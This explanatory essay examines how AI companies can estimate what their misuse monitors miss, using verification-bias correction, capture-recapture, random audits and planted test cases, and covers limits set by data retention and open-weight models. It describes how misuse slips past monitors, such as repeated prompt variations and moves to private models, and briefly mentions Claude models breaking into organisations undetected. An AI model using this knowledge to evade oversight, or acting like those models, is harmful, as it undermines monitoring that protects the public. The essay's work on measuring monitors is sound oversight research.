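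Companies that search hard and publish what they find also look worse than companies that don't. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, warns that its counts "track who publishes" and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures depend on how much each company invests in detection. Anthropic's long list of published failures may therefore be partly due to more searching and openness. The databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

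The share of incidents that monitors detect depends on who kept the record. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) studied 480 incidents from the AIID and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, in which automated monitors detected 61.7% of the incidents and people reported the other 38.3%.

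Neither figure measures recall on misuse. Mumtaz and colleagues excluded malicious misuse, and Chen and colleagues studied problems such as slow service, failed deployments and bad output. The difference between the figures still shows how the source of the data affects which problems are counted. A problem that a company detects and fixes quietly seldom reaches the press, so a database built on news will contain few problems that monitoring caught. A company's own records will contain many of these, but few problems that neither its staff nor its customers noticed.

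Chen and colleagues' comparison with Microsoft's other cloud services is more useful because both sets of incidents come from the same company. People reported only 13.7% of incidents in the other services. One reason for the gap is that Microsoft had adapted many of its AI monitors from tools built for ordinary cloud services. Users were often the ones who noticed when a model gave bad answers. Monitors may have similar trouble with misuse, because detecting it also requires judging what a text means.

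### Checking only what the monitor flagged

Human review usually starts with a flag, so an AI company learns a lot about its monitor's false alarms but very little about what the monitor misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises, for example, when doctors take biopsies mainly from patients whose scans look abnormal.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 80 harmful ones. They also read a random 100 of the 9,000 unflagged conversations and find 2 harmful ones. If the company counts only the cases it has confirmed, the monitor's recall appears to be

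80 / (80 + 2) ≈ 98%

But each of those 100 conversations stands for 90 unflagged ones, so the 2 harmful ones represent about 180. The corrected recall is

80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

Begg and Greenes proposed this correction for medical tests in 1983. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) apply it to a hypothetical cancer scan, and the scan's estimated recall falls from 91% to 57%.

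The same bias makes false alarms look more common than they are. In the example, the reviewers confirmed that 920 flagged and 98 unflagged conversations were harmless, which gives a false positive rate of 90% before weighting and about 9% after. A company can know its monitor's precision well while knowing almost nothing about its recall. Precision needs no correction, because the reviewers read every flagged conversation and found 8% of them harmful.

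The corrected figure is shaky because it depends on a tiny number of missed cases:

| Harmful conversations found in the random 100 | Estimated number missed | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90 | 47% |
| 2 | 180 | 31% |
| 3 | 270 | 23% |
| 4 | 360 | 18% |

Finding 2 in 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, which puts the recall between 11% and 79%. Cronin and Vickers give a real example, a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no missed cases. They calculate that a single missed case would have cut this to 70%.

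The correction also assumes that only the monitor's result affects whether someone checks a conversation. If reviewers opened some unflagged conversations because a user had complained, those conversations would be worse than average, so it would be wrong to let each one represent 90 others.

### Estimating the total from two sources

Even without a random sample, a company can estimate how much misuse it missed by using capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. For misuse, the two catches could be the cases a monitor finds and the cases outsiders report.

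Suppose the monitor finds 60 cases, outside reports reveal 40, and 20 appear in both. The monitor found half of the cases that outsiders reported. If it also found half of all cases, the total is

60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two sources found 80 different cases between them, so about 40 remain undiscovered.

This works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that a case the monitor finds is no more likely than any other to prompt an outside report. In practice, both may favour the same obvious cases. Suppose there are really 280 cases, most of them subtle:

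| | Real cases | Found by the monitor | Reported by outsiders | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 60 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| Subtle | 220 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 280 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The sources are independent within each group, but blatant cases are much more likely to appear in both. The company would get the same counts of 60, 40 and 20, so it would again estimate 120 cases and miss the other 160. It would believe its monitor had a recall of 50%, when the real figure was 21%.

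Public health researchers have the same difficulty. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that severe cases are more likely to enter official records, which can make the estimated total too small and the records look more complete than they are. Estimating each group separately would give the right answer in the example, but the estimate for subtle cases would be unstable because only one of them appears in both sources. A second match would halve it from 220 to 110.

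The estimated total can also be too high. If the monitor's flags lead to bans before anyone gets hurt, those cases will have no victims to report them, and the overlap between flags and victims' reports will be too small. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a warning that researchers can't test the assumption of independence directly.

OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported, so capture-recapture would estimate that the monitor had missed nothing. But employees probably reported mostly the obvious failures, so that estimate could be far too low.

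*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method where the true total was known. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly shutting down the software that collected their logs, then estimated how many actions no log had captured. Two of the three sources were activity logs, which lost records in the same outages. The third was the system's final state, which showed many of the agents' changes even if the logs had missed them.

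With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, out of roughly 330.

This experiment counted lost log entries, so it doesn't directly measure misuse. But two classifiers that read the same transcripts may well resemble Theodoro's two activity logs, because both could miss well-disguised misuse. A company would probably learn more by comparing one classifier with a source that doesn't rely on the transcripts, such as police reports. It also shouldn't rely on the width of the estimate's interval to judge whether the estimate is accurate. In one of Theodoro's simulations,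 the logs were somewhat more likely to lose actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before.

### Looking for the misses

A random audit is the most direct way to measure what a monitor misses. Reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations and count the harmful ones. If they check n conversations and find none, the true rate could still be as high as about

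3 / n

at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which drug researchers use when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. It works because, if the true rate were 3/n, the chance of n clean checks in a row would be only about 5%.

Severe misuse is so rare that the audit has to be very large. If reviewers found no misuse in 3,000 conversations, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 harmful conversations on a service with 100 million. To rule out a rate above one in a million, reviewers would have to check 3 million conversations and find no misuse. At ten minutes each, that would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years for one full-time reviewer.

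Reviewers can make an audit more efficient by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This finds more of the misuse that the classifier narrowly missed, but does little to find misuse that received a very low score. A language model could read far more conversations than people can, though it might miss the same disguised misuse that the monitor missed.

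*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The same question applies to reviews of AI conversations. If reviewers find no misuse in n randomly sampled conversations, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, assuming they recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 6/n. It could be much higher for dual-use biology, where the messages may not reveal the user's purpose.

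Audits also require staff to read the private conversations of people who have done nothing suspicious, and rules that protect those people can make verification bias worse. Anthropic began keeping some business customers' data in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no staff can read these conversations by default, and that approved reviewers get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. This protects privacy, but if flags are the main route to human review, the company will learn little about what its classifiers miss.

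Planted test cases avoid this problem. Staff create harmful sessions, hide them in ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor catches. They know these sessions are harmful because they wrote them. If the reviewers don't know which cases are planted, the test also measures whether they respond properly to the flags. Anthropic used a similar method when it hid dangerous commands in its paid testers' coding sessions.

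Staff can test a monitor by planting cases of misuse, but they can plant only the kinds they think of. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted cases, but those cases resemble only 30% of real misuse. From that 30%, the monitor would catch 27% of all misuse (0.9 × 30%). It could catch anywhere from none to all of the other 70%, so its overall recall could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Planted cases are therefore better for checking that a monitor still works than for estimating how much misuse it misses.

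Reports from victims are valuable because they don't depend on the monitor. Sidhu and colleagues note that some harms, especially diffuse ones, are discovered only if the people affected report them. But a victim has to notice the harm, suspect that AI was involved and know whom to tell. Someone who receives a phishing email usually can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed anything. Distillation and weapons research may have no victim until much later, if ever. A company can also mishandle the reports it gets, as OpenAI did when its support staff answered Allan Brooks with generic replies.

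Police could provide a particularly good sample. When they solve a serious crime, they could check whether the offender had used an AI service, and the provider could then check whether its monitors had flagged the account. Because the police would choose cases independently of the flags, the share flagged would be a fair estimate of recall for solved crimes of that type. It would not cover unsolved crimes, whose perpetrators may also have been more careful with AI. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

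AI companies can also find missed misuse by sharing the cases they catch. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, argues for a central reporting system through which developers could warn one another about users who move between models. If Anthropic reported an actor, another company could search its own records for that actor and find misuse that its monitor had missed. But this only helps once one company has found the actor, and companies with similar classifiers may all miss the same cases.

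Laws that require reporting have a similar limit. De Mello Barreto warns that if companies have to report only the problems they discover, some may choose not to look. The current laws also do little for outside researchers. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive, and that California's law covers only very serious events and doesn't require public disclosure. Sidhu and colleagues write that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries use to find dangers before anyone gets hurt.

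Outside access to logs would let people with no stake in the result look for missed cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold developers accountable if the records stay inside the company. Even preparing for outside scrutiny can help. Anthropic found the fourth Claude incident, which its first search had missed, while collecting material for METR. But outside investigators can examine only the records that the company logged and knows to hand over. Theodoro notes that security measures can prove that nobody altered a log, but not that the log is complete.

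### Where providers cannot look

All of these methods need some record, and providers keep little or none for customers with zero data retention. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

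Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its zero data retention agreements, but stores the text itself only where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. The results might show that an account triggers a classifier unusually often, but they can't be used to test a better classifier later, because that requires the text.

The two companies have chosen different remedies for their most powerful models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days, even for most customers who otherwise have zero data retention. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, which is hard to spot when each request is checked separately. OpenAI is instead testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and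 sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

A thirty-day retention period is long enough to detect many campaigns in progress, but not to study failures that surface later. Anthropic's January break-in went undetected for about seven months, and eight months passed between the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ban and her attack. Anthropic keeps flagged data for longer and deletes the rest. That makes sense for privacy, but the company loses the records of what its monitors missed, so any retrospective test on the surviving logs would overstate recall.

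Some customers can now avoid Anthropic's retention rule by storing the records in their own cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts then go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. A bank whose employee is misusing Claude may be better able than Anthropic to investigate. But if the customer itself is misusing Claude, the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic may also never learn whether the flags were correct, which would make it hard to measure even precision.

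Providers have even less to examine when people run models on their own machines. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without an account, and the developer receives no prompts or replies. De Mello Barreto concludes that providers cannot examine such use unless someone retrieves the device. He says the same of techniques, still in development, that would let a model process encrypted text the provider cannot read.

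Capture-recapture can't fill this gap, because it estimates only the number of cases that had some chance of appearing in the sources. If another 1,000 cases happened on private machines and nobody traced them to AI, the estimate in the earlier example would still be 120.

The people who switch to private models are also probably not typical of those who misuse AI. A cautious fraudster who has already lost a ChatGPT account has good reason to switch, while a careless one may stay. Better monitoring on the large services could therefore reduce recorded misuse more than total misuse, and providers couldn't see the difference in their own data.
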